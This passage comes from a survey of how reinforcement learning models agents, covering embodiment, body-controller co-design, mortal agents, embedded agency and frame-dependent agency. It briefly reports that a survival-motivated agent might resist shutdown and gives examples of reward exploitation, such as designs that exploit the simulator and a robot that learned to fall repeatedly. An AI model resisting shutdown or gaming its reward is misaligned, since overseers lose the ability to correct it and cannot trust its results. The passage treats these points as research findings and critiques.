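| Output of a learning algorithm with fixed data and candidate functions | yes, for many algorithms | the algorithm makes the same calculations |
| Return from the policy of Jiang's f\* | yes | its definition uses only predictions and averages |
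| Values of individual states and actions, including Q\* | no | they depend on which situations count as different states |
| Optimal policy and v\* | no | some boundaries allow policies that use information the real agent lacks |
| Agent function | no | its inputs and outputs change |
| Minimum number of agent states | no | memory can move into the environment |

The first five rows follow Jiang's analysis. He also lists the Bellman error among the quantities that change with the boundary. This error is the gap between the estimated value of an action in a state and the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Sutton and Barto had shown that no amount of ordinary data is enough to learn it. Jiang considers this unsurprising, because the same data are compatible with several boundaries, and each may give a different error.

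Moving the line between agent and environment can shift memory from one to the other. The thermostat with two thresholds needs two states if the relay that stores its last action is part of the agent. If the relay is part of the environment and the thermostat can observe its position, the agent needs only one state, because the latest observation is enough to choose the next action. The room's temperature follows the same course in both cases.

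A claim that an agent is optimal, has a certain amount of memory or contains a world model is therefore incomplete without a stated boundary between agent and environment. The boundary is one part of a reference frame, the set of prior choices we use to judge whether a system is an agent, and some models have no fixed boundary. But a designer who wants to compare two complete robots doesn't have to settle any of this first, because she can run each from the same starting conditions and count the cans it collects.

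## What a body changes

Two can-collecting robots can run the same program and still bring back different numbers of cans. Suppose both search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, but searching drains one robot's battery 10% of the time and the other's 20% of the time. The value of a full battery is then about 18.3 for the first robot and 16.9 for the second. The robots have the same interface and the same agent function, so the difference comes from their bodies. Abel and colleagues include embodiment among the questions a standard model of the agent should clarify, but researchers use the word in several ways.

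### What "embodied" means

Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, separated six meanings.

| Meaning | What it requires | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | the system and its environment can each disturb the other's state | software agents, and a rock in the wind |
| Historical | the system results from a history of interaction with its environment | organisms, and perhaps programs that organise themselves |
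| Physical | a physical body | robots, but also chairs and tables |
| Organismoid | a body like an organism's in some relevant respect | a wheeled robot with microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears |
| Organismic | a living body that produces and maintains itself | all organisms, but no robot of the time |
| Social | bodily states, such as posture, that play a part in social interaction | a person who unconsciously copies another's posture |

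The first meaning has the most exact definition, from Quick and colleagues. They illustrated it with a granite outcrop in Antarctica, where the rock and the wind disturb each other. Riegler (2002) complained in *When is a cognitive system embodied?* that nobody seemed able to define embodiment without including trivial cases like this one.

Ziemke found it hard to say how sensors and motors differ from other channels of disturbance, which complicates the obvious remedy of requiring them. The problem is easier once someone has chosen an interface, because a sensor is then whatever produces the observations and a motor is whatever carries out the actions. An embodied agent here means one that senses and acts through a body with its own physical properties, such as weight, strength and wear. The granite outcrop is not an embodied agent because it has no actions to choose between.

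Inputs and outputs are therefore not enough. An interface lists the commands a robot can send to its legs, but it doesn't determine how heavy the legs are or where each foot lands.

### Martin's case for the body

In *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously*, Martin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of bodies. On what he calls the informational view, a body only delivers sensory data and carries out commands. He prefers the instrumental view, on which the body does some of the decision-making.

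His best example is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of jointed legs that walks stably without sensors or motors. The shape and arrangement of the legs produce steps that a program would otherwise have to command. Similarly, a rock climber saves effort by letting her skeleton bear her weight instead of her muscles. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Researchers normally count only the engine commands as actions and treat the momentum as part of the environment.

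Bodies also give structure to experience. Neighbouring pixels in a camera image tend to be related, and designers exploit this with networks built for images. If an engineer connected the pixels in a random order, such a network would lose its advantage, and the agent would have to discover which pixels were neighbours. Martin wants algorithms that can do this for any set of sensors, since a long-lived robot may go through several failures and upgrades. He adds that tools can extend a body, as they do for crows, which use them to do things they otherwise couldn't.

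These examples show that a good body can make control easier, but not that an agent must count the body as part of itself to benefit. A Mountain Car agent learns to use the car's momentum even though the model treats that momentum as part of the environment. Martin accepts that an agent can discover such behaviour by trial and error if the reward favours it, but leaves open whether all such behaviour can arise this way. The passive walker is also an awkward example of agency, because Martin defines an agent as a system that receives observations and returns actions, and the walker does neither.

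### Two places to put the body

The textbook rule puts the body outside the agent. If x is the state of the surroundings and b the state of the body, the environment's dynamics are

p(x′, b′ | x, b, a)

where the action a is a command to the motors. The alternative is to describe the agent as a pair (m, c), with a body design m and a controller c, and to write f(m, c) for how well the pair performs.

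| Task | Body in the environment | Body in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to control one body | easy, because ordinary learning methods apply | harder, because the agent's outputs are forces it cannot set at will |
| Comparing two bodies | awkward, because each creates a different environment | easy, because two agents face the same environment |
| Describing wear or a low battery | a change in the environment's state | a change in the agent, even if its program stays the same |
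| Moving a controller to a new body | the same agent in a new environment | a new agent |

If the body is part of the agent, the agent state also includes quantities such as joint angles. These vary continuously, so the definition of a bounded agent, which requires finitely many states, applies only after rounding them.

*Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) separates the agent, the body and the environment. In many animals, the agent corresponds to the nervous system, the body to the muscles, skeleton and senses, and the environment to the outside world. The paper calls this division a modelling choice to be made case by case, and its learning algorithm still treats the body and the outside world together as the environment.

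### Learning a body along with a policy

Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, let simulated walkers learn the dimensions of their legs while learning to walk. One list of numbers held both the weights of the policy network and the sizes of the leg parts, which could change by up to 75%. The search repeated three steps:

1. Draw 192 lists at random from a probability distribution.
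2. Build the body each list describes and let it attempt the task 16 times.
3. Shift the distribution towards the lists that earned more reward.

These are the average scores over ten runs of the whole search:

| Task | Original body | Learned body |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | 3,139 | 5,267 |
| Two-legged walker, gentle ground | 345 | 354 |
| Two-legged walker, obstacles and pits | 300 | 326 |

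On the obstacle course, nine of the ten runs with a learned body beat every run with the original one, while the tenth scored only 292. In the run Ha describes in detail, learning the body also cut the time to solve the course from 40 hours to 12. The walkers mostly developed longer, thinner legs. When the reward also favoured small legs, a walker on gentle ground managed with 8% of the original leg area, but the obstacle course required 27%.

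Ha's program classifies the leg sizes as parameters of the environment, but it learns them the same way it learns the policy. This works because a search algorithm can adjust any number that affects the reward, whether it belongs to the agent or the environment. However, the method could only resize existing parts, whereas Karl Sims had already evolved new kinds of body in the 1990s. Without the 75% limits, the search could also produce unrealistic designs that exploited the simulator.

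Researchers now usually separate the two searches, as Ha suggested. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, which in the notation above is

m\* = argmax[m] f(m, c\*(m)), where c\*(m) = argmax[c] f(m, c)

An inner search finds the best controller for each body, and an outer search compares the results. Suppose a short-legged robot scores 10 with a gait suited to short legs. With long legs it scores 6 if it keeps that gait, but 14 once it has learned a new one. A search that tests the long legs with the old gait will reject them.

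*Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by predicting how the controller will adapt when the body changes. It reports more stable training and better final performance than the standard algorithm it builds on. The field now has a survey, *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), but *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) notes that most research is still about locomotion, with little systematic work on handling objects.

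### Learning without resets

Simulators often return a robot to its starting position after a fixed time or a fall. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) removed the timed resets but kept those after falls, because learning to stand up again is much harder. Soft Actor-Critic estimates the value of actions and trains a policy to choose valuable ones, with a bonus for randomness.

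Their main test used a simulated arm with two joints, which received a reward of 100 each time its tip reached a target and slowed down there. They ran the algorithm ten times for a million steps, with and without a reset every 50 steps. Without resets, most runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm visited a narrower range of positions and often stood still or got stuck at the limit of a joint.

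Farrahi and Mahmood traced the problem to the value estimates. These probably differed too much between situations, so the policy kept repeating a few actions that looked valuable. In simulation, normalising the signals inside the network that estimates values restored performance, and so did making the policy more random whenever rewards stopped improving. In a test on a real robot arm, with one run per method, only the extra randomness worked, while normalisation led to emergency stops.

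Some other simulated robots learned without timed resets or any other remedy. The difficulty may also not be specific to bodies, since a program exploring a website could get stuck on one page in the same way. But a reset hides the important fact that, for an agent with a body, the consequences of one attempt carry over to the next. In another of their experiments, a one-legged robot learned to dive forward and fall repeatedly, because this was faster than hopping and the simulator always stood it up again. Penalizing each fall solved the problem.

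### Mortality and care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that designers should stop protecting agents from such consequences. Their starting point is that an embodied agent is a subset of its environment. They then define several properties:

- Sensitivity means that states of the environment can change the agent's sensors, policy or motors.
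- Mortality means that the agent can enter a terminal state, which no action can leave and from which nobody resets it.
- Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states.
- Vulnerability is the extent to which changes to the agent's sensors, policy or motors make a terminal state more likely.
- Empowerment is the influence of the agent's actions over future states, including how well it can predict their effects.

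In a world without chance, a common measure of empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and one that can no longer move has 0.

An ordinary MDP can already express mortality. Suppose nobody rescues a can-collecting robot when its battery runs flat, so it stops forever and earns no further reward. The value of a full battery then falls from 14.4 to about 8.8 for a robot that always searches, but stays the same for one that recharges in time. The environment's dynamics can also include worn sensors and weakening motors. If the model keeps the policy outside the environment, however, it can't represent damage to the policy. That requires a model in which the environment carries out the agent's computation.

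Christov-Moore and colleagues expect these conditions to produce agents that cope well with new situations and care for others. A mortal agent that tries to survive for a long time should keep its options open. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so it often benefits from keeping those agents in good condition. It may also come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

The link between mortality and care seems weak. The proposal includes no new experiment, and in one study it cites, agents that needed to keep themselves alive and could see their partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the designers made the partner's needs part of the agents' own drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues also admit that an agent motivated to survive might resist being shut down, though they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

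### Does every agent have a body?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that intelligence requires a body. Ziemke quotes Pfeifer and Scheier, who held that intelligence cannot exist merely as an abstract algorithm and needs a physical instantiation. A chess program is an obvious counterexample, because it chooses good moves without limbs, weight or a position in space. One reply is that the program always runs on a physical computer, which is its body.

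This reply is true of every agent anyone has run, but it makes the claim almost trivial, because the claim then excludes only agents that exist purely as mathematics, such as AIXI. The reply also removes the contrast between a robot and a chess program that the claim was meant to explain. An engineer can move the chess program to a different computer of the same speed and memory and it will play the same moves, but if she moves a walking robot's controller to a body with different legs, the robot may fall over.

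*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that perception consists in mastering how sensations change with one's own movements, and that nothing is "climbable" or "graspable" except to a body that can climb or grasp. This is a good reason to doubt that perception is independent of action. But a file is also "editable" only to a program with permission to edit it, so the same dependence can exist without limbs. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) also describes a continuing debate about whether agents that act only in simulation can be embodied. It counts a simulated environment as physical if it enforces physical constraints.

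An agent in general does not need a body, though many tasks require one. The computer that runs a software agent can still affect what the agent does. For example, if a server overheats and slows down, a chess program may lose on time. Russell and Subramanian's model already covers this case.

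## Agents that are part of the world they act on

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on, and that environment carries out the agent's computation. Every agent built so far is embedded, but the usual picture, with one box for the agent and one for the environment, leaves this out. For example, a chess program on an overheated server is harder to model if the program's own search caused the overheating. The search heats the room and the hot room slows the search, but neither effect passes through the interface, which carries only chess moves.

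### What the two boxes assume

In the two-box picture, the agent and the environment affect each other only through actions and observations. This involves four assumptions about the agent's computation:

- The environment cannot read it.
- The environment cannot alter it.
- The environment cannot end it.
- It uses up nothing in the environment.

AIXI satisfies all four, because Hutter gave it a private working tape and unlimited computation. A bounded agent has limited memory or time, but the designer stipulates the limit, so thinking longer still doesn't use up anything in the environment.

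*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why these assumptions fail by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He doesn't have to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic", and want a theory that explains agents like Emmy equally well.

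A world large enough to contain Emmy may also contain copies of her, or something that can predict her, so the environment may be able to read her computation. If two robots run Emmy's program and have had the same experiences, they make the same decision without communicating. Whether Emmy controls one robot or both depends on what she counts as part of herself.

Emmy is made of the same parts as everything else, so the environment can alter or destroy her. She can also alter herself, but she then needs a way to check that the new version will still pursue her goals. Her own subroutines can also be a threat. If she creates one that only tries to make money for her project, it may propose plans that make more money by ruining the project.

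Finally, a physical agent's thinking always uses up some resource. Suppose planning takes enough power that the can-collecting robot's chance of draining its battery during a search rises from 20% to 30%. If the robot still searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low, the value of a full battery falls from 16.9 to 15.7. Planning is then worthwhile only if it improves the robot's choices enough to add more than the 1.2 lost.

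### A world too large to model in full

An agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world, so it can't store a model of the world that is accurate in every detail. For example, an agent with 3 bits of memory has 8 possible states, while a world of 10 bits, including those 3, has 1,024, so the agent can't have a different state for each state of the world.

The model must also describe the agent, including the model itself. This self-reference is possible because a program can contain a complete description of its own source code, through a technique called quining. The difficulty is modelling the rest of the world. Even if the world's laws were short enough to memorise, a simulation of the whole world would have to run on a small part of it, so it generally couldn't keep up with the world.

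This is a problem for Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that don't match the evidence. Emmy can't store even one fully correct entry. Demski and Garrabrant point out that many theoretical guarantees no longer hold if the true world is missing from the list. Suppose a robot assumes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. As the tosses continue, the robot will never stop switching between being almost certain of 40% and almost certain of 60%.

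Emmy can still have a useful model of part of the world. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models assumes that the agent observes the complete state of a finite environment. An embedded agent can't observe the complete state of the whole world, but it might come close to observing everything in a simplified description, such as whether its battery is high or low.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

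An agent that reasons about itself can also have trouble comparing its options. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it already knows it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero. The usual formula for the expected result of taking the $10 then divides zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant show that logical proof can lead to an even stranger result. Their agent knows its own source code and that of its world. It tries to prove a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

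Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument then has four steps:

1. If P has a proof, an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. The agent's proof system can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
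4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent reasons correctly throughout, and thinking for longer doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example treats the two bills differently, because the agent takes the $10 by default. If the agent acts on any proof it finds about the two options, its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

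This problem affects agents that choose by proving things about themselves. A Q-learning robot would try both bills and learn that ten is more than five. But learning can fail in a similar way if a false belief about an action stops the agent from ever trying it.

### Should there be two boxes at all?

A more radical objection is that the world should not be divided into an agent and an environment at all. In the two-box picture, the agent's box contains a rule that never changes. This may lead designers to look for a perfect rule before they switch a system on, instead of building a system that people can correct later. It may also lead them to neglect the sensors, motors and computers that carry out the rule.

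A robot that modelled itself this way would make a similar mistake. If it decided to turn left but a worn circuit made it turn right, it would look for the cause in its surroundings, because its model of itself contains nothing that could break.

This objection is weaker for learning than for damage, because a fixed function of the history can describe an agent that learns but not one whose policy a technician replaces. The model could allow some actions and observations to change the policy, but if they can change every part of it, many basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer apply, because they assume a fixed policy.

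The objection is a good reason to look for a model in which the environment can change the whole agent. It does not supply that model, and the two boxes still work well for designing something like a robot vacuum cleaner.

### When the environment computes the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) develops such a model in two stages. The first stage puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will actually run, which may be different. At this stage, a machine outside the environment with unlimited computing power still runs the agent. The second stage removes this machine, so the environment itself computes the agent. Orseau and Ring call this space-time embedding because the environment supplies both the agent's memory and its computing time.

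Write πₜ for the agent at step t, meaning its entire code and memory. The environment ρ gives a probability for each possible next agent, given all the earlier ones. The value of a sequence of agents is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ[πₜ] ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here u is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1 over all steps. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value:

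π\* = argmax[π₁ of at most l bits] V(π₁)

The length limit l applies only to the first agent. Without it, the best first agent might be an infinitely long program. After the start, the environment determines how large the agent becomes and how much computation it gets, so the model needs no separate time limit.

The definition no longer includes actions and observations. The environment can read all of the agent's memory and write anything to it, including what would normally count as an observation. The boundary between agent and environment may soon blur, and Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of the later πₜ as a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function evaluates.

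Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and change according to a simple rule based on their neighbours' states. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose a heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step without a shield and a 99% chance with one. If each of the next 100 steps has a weight of 0.01, the value is about 0.09 without the shield and 0.63 with it. The designer should choose the shield if it fits within the length limit. The winning program doesn't need to represent the utility function.

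This also avoids the five-and-ten problem for the designer, because she compares the results of different programs and doesn't have to ask what would happen if a program acted differently. The best program may or may not reason about itself.

When an environment can read an agent's code, two programs with the same agent function can have different values. For example, an environment could reward the thermostat's relay and punish a lookup table that behaves identically. For any agent, Orseau and Ring define an environment that reads the agent's code, always gives that agent a reward of 0, and gives every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

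The equation also doesn't explain how an agent can safely improve itself. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two problems that Fallenstein and Soares found in a version of this framework based on formal logic. One is the procrastination paradox, in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. For example, a robot might leave a job to tomorrow's version of itself, which leaves it to the next day's version, and so on.

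The other problem, which MIRI calls the Löbian obstacle, is that an agent may be unable to justify even an obviously safe change to its own code. Suppose it accepts a new version only if it can prove that everything the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, that system would have to prove that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones.

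### An automaton in a bigger world

The big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024, is that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, and may do better by continually updating an approximate one.

For example, suppose a robot can store only one number, its prediction of how many cans the next search will find. It moves between two floors and makes 100 searches on each visit. Every search finds four cans on one floor and none on the other. The best fixed prediction is two, which gives an average squared error of 4. A robot that predicts whatever its last search found is wrong only on the first search after changing floors, so its average squared error is 0.16.

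Researchers usually create this situation by limiting an agent's memory or computation. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, argue that such limits can be arbitrary and can prevent researchers from studying what happens when an agent's capacity grows. They instead derive the limit from the agent's place in the environment.

Their environment is universal, meaning that it can simulate any algorithm, and local, meaning that every cell follows the same rule and depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life has both properties. An embedded agent is an automaton with five parts:

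- a set X of input cells, which hold its observations
- a set Y of output cells, which hold its actions
- a set Θ of internal cells, which hold its agent state
- an update rule u, which takes the input and the internal state and gives the next internal state
- an output rule π, which takes the input and the internal state and gives the output

These parts closely resemble those of a bounded agent, but here the environment's own dynamics carry out u and π.

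The main proposition applies when the input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that could affect the internal cells within some number of steps, k. In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so for an internal block of 10 × 10 cells, these surroundings are a ring of 44 cells for one step and a band of 300 cells for five steps. Under this condition, the internal state and the input together determine the next internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton then faces a partially observable Markov decision process and acts on it using a policy with memory.

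The two-box model is therefore a special case of the embedded model, under a checkable condition. One limitation is that the agent is a fixed set of cells. A moving pattern, such as the heart that may drift across the grid in Orseau and Ring's example, would leave the cells that define this automaton.

A second proposition is that the size of the automaton's internal state space limits its capacity. With ten internal cells that are each on or off, it has at most 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, so it can't produce every behaviour. This is true of any agent with finitely many states. Embedding adds a reason for the limit, since any agent in a finite part of an unbounded world must be smaller than that world. The automaton also can't read arbitrarily small details of the environment, and the environment may need several steps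 to simulate one step of the agent.

### Measuring continual adaptation

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such agents, called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

K measures the complexity of behaviour as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Interactivity is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable. A robot that always searches has almost no interactivity, because a very short program describes its future with or without its past. A robot that tosses a coin at every step also has almost none, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. The highest interactivity an agent can reach provably increases with its capacity.

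Their "thesis" is that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, which they acknowledge is speculative. One reason to doubt it is that a robot could score about 1,000 bits over the next 1,000 steps without ever learning anything. It would only have to endlessly repeat a random sequence of 1,000 actions, because its past would then contain the whole sequence.

They also prove that an agent becomes suboptimal if it stops learning, but in the proof for automata, "stops learning" means that the agent's internal state stops changing. By that definition, the repeating robot is still learning, because its internal state has to change to keep track of its place in the sequence.

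K generally can't be computed, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and interactivity is the reduction in squared error that comes from learning. If the frozen copy's squared errors add up to 50 and the learning copy's to 20, the score is 30. Once a predictor can accurately predict a repeated sequence, more learning doesn't reduce its error, so it is harder to score well on this version through repetition. But a predictor that stops learning scores zero by definition, so part of the result about continual learning follows from how interactivity is measured.

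In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chose each action from the previous one, with the aim of producing actions that the frozen predictor would get wrong and the learning predictor would get right. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear design, could not sustain this, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep linear networks succeeded by producing a changing wave. Adding depth to them helped a lot, and adding width helped slightly.

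These experiments provide useful evidence about learning algorithms, but they did not place an agent inside a universal environment. The networks also had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that unstable training may partly explain why the nonlinear ones failed.

### Why AIXI cannot learn about another AIXI

AIXI has far more computing power than its environment, and its hypotheses about that environment are all programs. No program can compute AIXI, so if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses.

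*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains the consequence using the grain of truth condition, which requires a learner to give the true environment positive weight. A Bayesian learner that satisfies this condition will eventually make accurate predictions. Two AIXIs that interact with each other do not satisfy it, so neither has this guarantee.

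Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. If agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its list, agent 1's best policy may change. Agent 2 then has to add agent 1's new policy, which may change agent 2's policy again. To avoid this cycle, the list must already contain the policies that the agents will adopt when they use it.

Earlier researchers solved this problem for agents outside their environment by using a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so the program outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability.

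### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues also change what the hypotheses describe. Each hypothesis is now a universe, which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its observations. After acting and observing the result, the agent updates its beliefs on both the action and the result, so its own behaviour can be evidence about the rest of the world.

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent gives a 60% probability to a universe in which the other player is its exact copy, and 40% to one in which the other player decides by tossing a fair coin. In both, it initially gives itself a 50% chance of cooperating.

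| | Chance that the other player cooperates | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| The agent betrays | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |

The agent therefore cooperates, and would do so whenever it thought the other player was more than about 43% likely to be a copy of it. An agent that assumed the other player had a 50% chance of cooperating, whatever the agent itself did, would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from betraying, so it would betray.

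This result depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and the agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it suits current prediction models. The example therefore does not show that embedded agents in general must cooperate with their copies.

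An agent with a separate model of its environment can also behave this way if it believes that the environment copies its actions. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their agent's belief is easier to justify. Their agent favours universes with short descriptions, and two copies of one program take less space to describe than two unrelated programs.

An agent can predict its own actions and still lack a grain of truth. Another recent version of AIXI predicts its actions and observations together but lies outside its own set of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues therefore extend reflective oracles to universes. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which averages the predictions of programs that can consult the inductor itself, and prove that a consistent version exists.

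All agents that use the inductor must have the same prior beliefs, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite horizon. Reflective oracles avoid these restrictions, but can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish. An engineer could not build either device exactly. The resulting agents may include themselves in their hypotheses, but they still use far more computation than a physical agent could.

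Even when an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, accurate predictions do not guarantee good actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, agents can hold beliefs that make their own policies look optimal and that their experience never contradicts. For example, a robot might always wait because it believes that searching would lead to disaster, and so never find out that it is wrong.

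Agents outside their environment can have the same problem, but being part of the environment may make it worse, because the robot could also treat its own searching as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. This resembles the five-and-ten problem, except that the robot's mistake comes from its starting beliefs rather than from a proof.

### What realism costs

The three replacements drop different assumptions of the two-box picture, and none gives a complete account of a physical agent.

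| Model | Can the environment change the agent's code? | What limits the agent? | What happens to actions and observations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no | nothing | they pass between separate machines |
| Orseau and Ring | yes | the environment's memory and computation | they have no separate place in the definition |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | only as a change in its internal state | its number of cells and the environment's speed | they are the contents of particular cells |
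| Meulemans and colleagues | not in the main theory | the length of its planning, in one version | one model predicts both |

Orseau and Ring go furthest in treating the agent as part of its world, but their approach also has the largest drawbacks. They concede that for narrow tasks their framework may be a step back from Russell and Subramanian's, because it makes reasoning about an agent's actions less explicit. They also admit that researchers know too little about ρ, the universe in which the agent would run. For any given ρ, a best starting program exists because the length limit allows only finitely many programs, but the equation gives no practical way to find it.

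The alternatives are clear again if the designer chooses between starting programs, instead of the agent choosing between actions. She can compare a robot that searches with one that waits, as long as she stays outside the model. But designers are also part of the world, as Orseau and Ring point out, so a complete model would have to include her choice too.

Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent gives every action a probability above zero, so all its alternatives remain possible. This prevents the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, but doesn't ensure that the agent's beliefs about unlikely actions are accurate.

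Repairing the two-box model is often easier than replacing it. If planning drains the robot's battery, a designer can treat the amount of planning as an action and the battery level as part of the environment's state. All the usual theorems still apply. This works as long as the rule that chooses the actions stays intact and nothing else in the world can read or copy it. If a technician may rewrite that rule, or a second robot is running it, adding a variable to the environment may not be enough.

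## Is being an agent relative to how a system is described?

Under the broadest definition of an agent, even a rolling rock qualifies if someone describes its movements as actions. Many researchers want a stricter standard that includes a bacterium and excludes the rock. They disagree about whether the facts about a system are enough to apply such a standard, or whether someone must first choose how to describe the system.

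### Conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, started from the everyday idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals, in an environment. They derived three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its interaction with the environment.
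- Normativity: the system regulates this interaction according to norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors don't serve any norm, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's own need to stay alive, but the cat, not the kitten, is the source of the interaction. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

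Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to repeatedly change the conditions of its interaction with the environment, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff, but they admit that this account is incomplete. Requiring the system to supply the energy would exclude a gliding bird, which gets most of its energy from the wind. Defining asymmetry by statistical influence doesn't work well either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with gravity and the air in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start.

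According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can determine whether a system meets these conditions without making some prior choices:

1. A system has agency only if it meets all four conditions.
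2. Individuality requires a choice of boundary, and most systems have several plausible ones, as with the blind person's stick.
3. Source of action requires a choice of causal variables. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall seems not to be the source of its own fall, while a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. To justify such a verdict, someone needs a causal model, and has to decide what to include in it.
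4. Having a goal requires a principle for excluding meaningless goals, because every system behaves as if it had some goal.
5. Adaptation requires a choice of which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but the policy itself never changes.
6. The verdict on agency is therefore relative to these four choices, which together form a reference frame.

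Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof, and they name both as next steps. They expect the conclusion to hold under definitions of agency with different conditions too.

The premise about boundaries adds little support to the argument. If we move the boundary, we are asking about a different system, so a different answer is unsurprising. A person and her hand differ in weight, but that doesn't show that weight is relative. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument also rests on the other three conditions.

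### The rock and the broken thermostat

A rock rolling down a hill is one of Dennett's puzzle cases. The table below gives two possible frames for it, both with the boundary at the rock's surface.

| Condition | Permissive frame | Strict frame |
|---|---|---|
| Source of action | the rock's own weight and shape help cause its movement | the slope and gravity move the rock |
| Goal | any goal that fits, such as reaching the bottom | only goals that improve predictions |
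| Adaptation | any change of path, such as a bounce off a log | only changes that would keep serving the goal in new conditions |
| Verdict | an agent | not an agent |

Both columns describe the same rock, so whether it counts as an agent depends on the frame. But under the permissive frame, almost everything that moves would count as an agent, which is a good reason not to use it.

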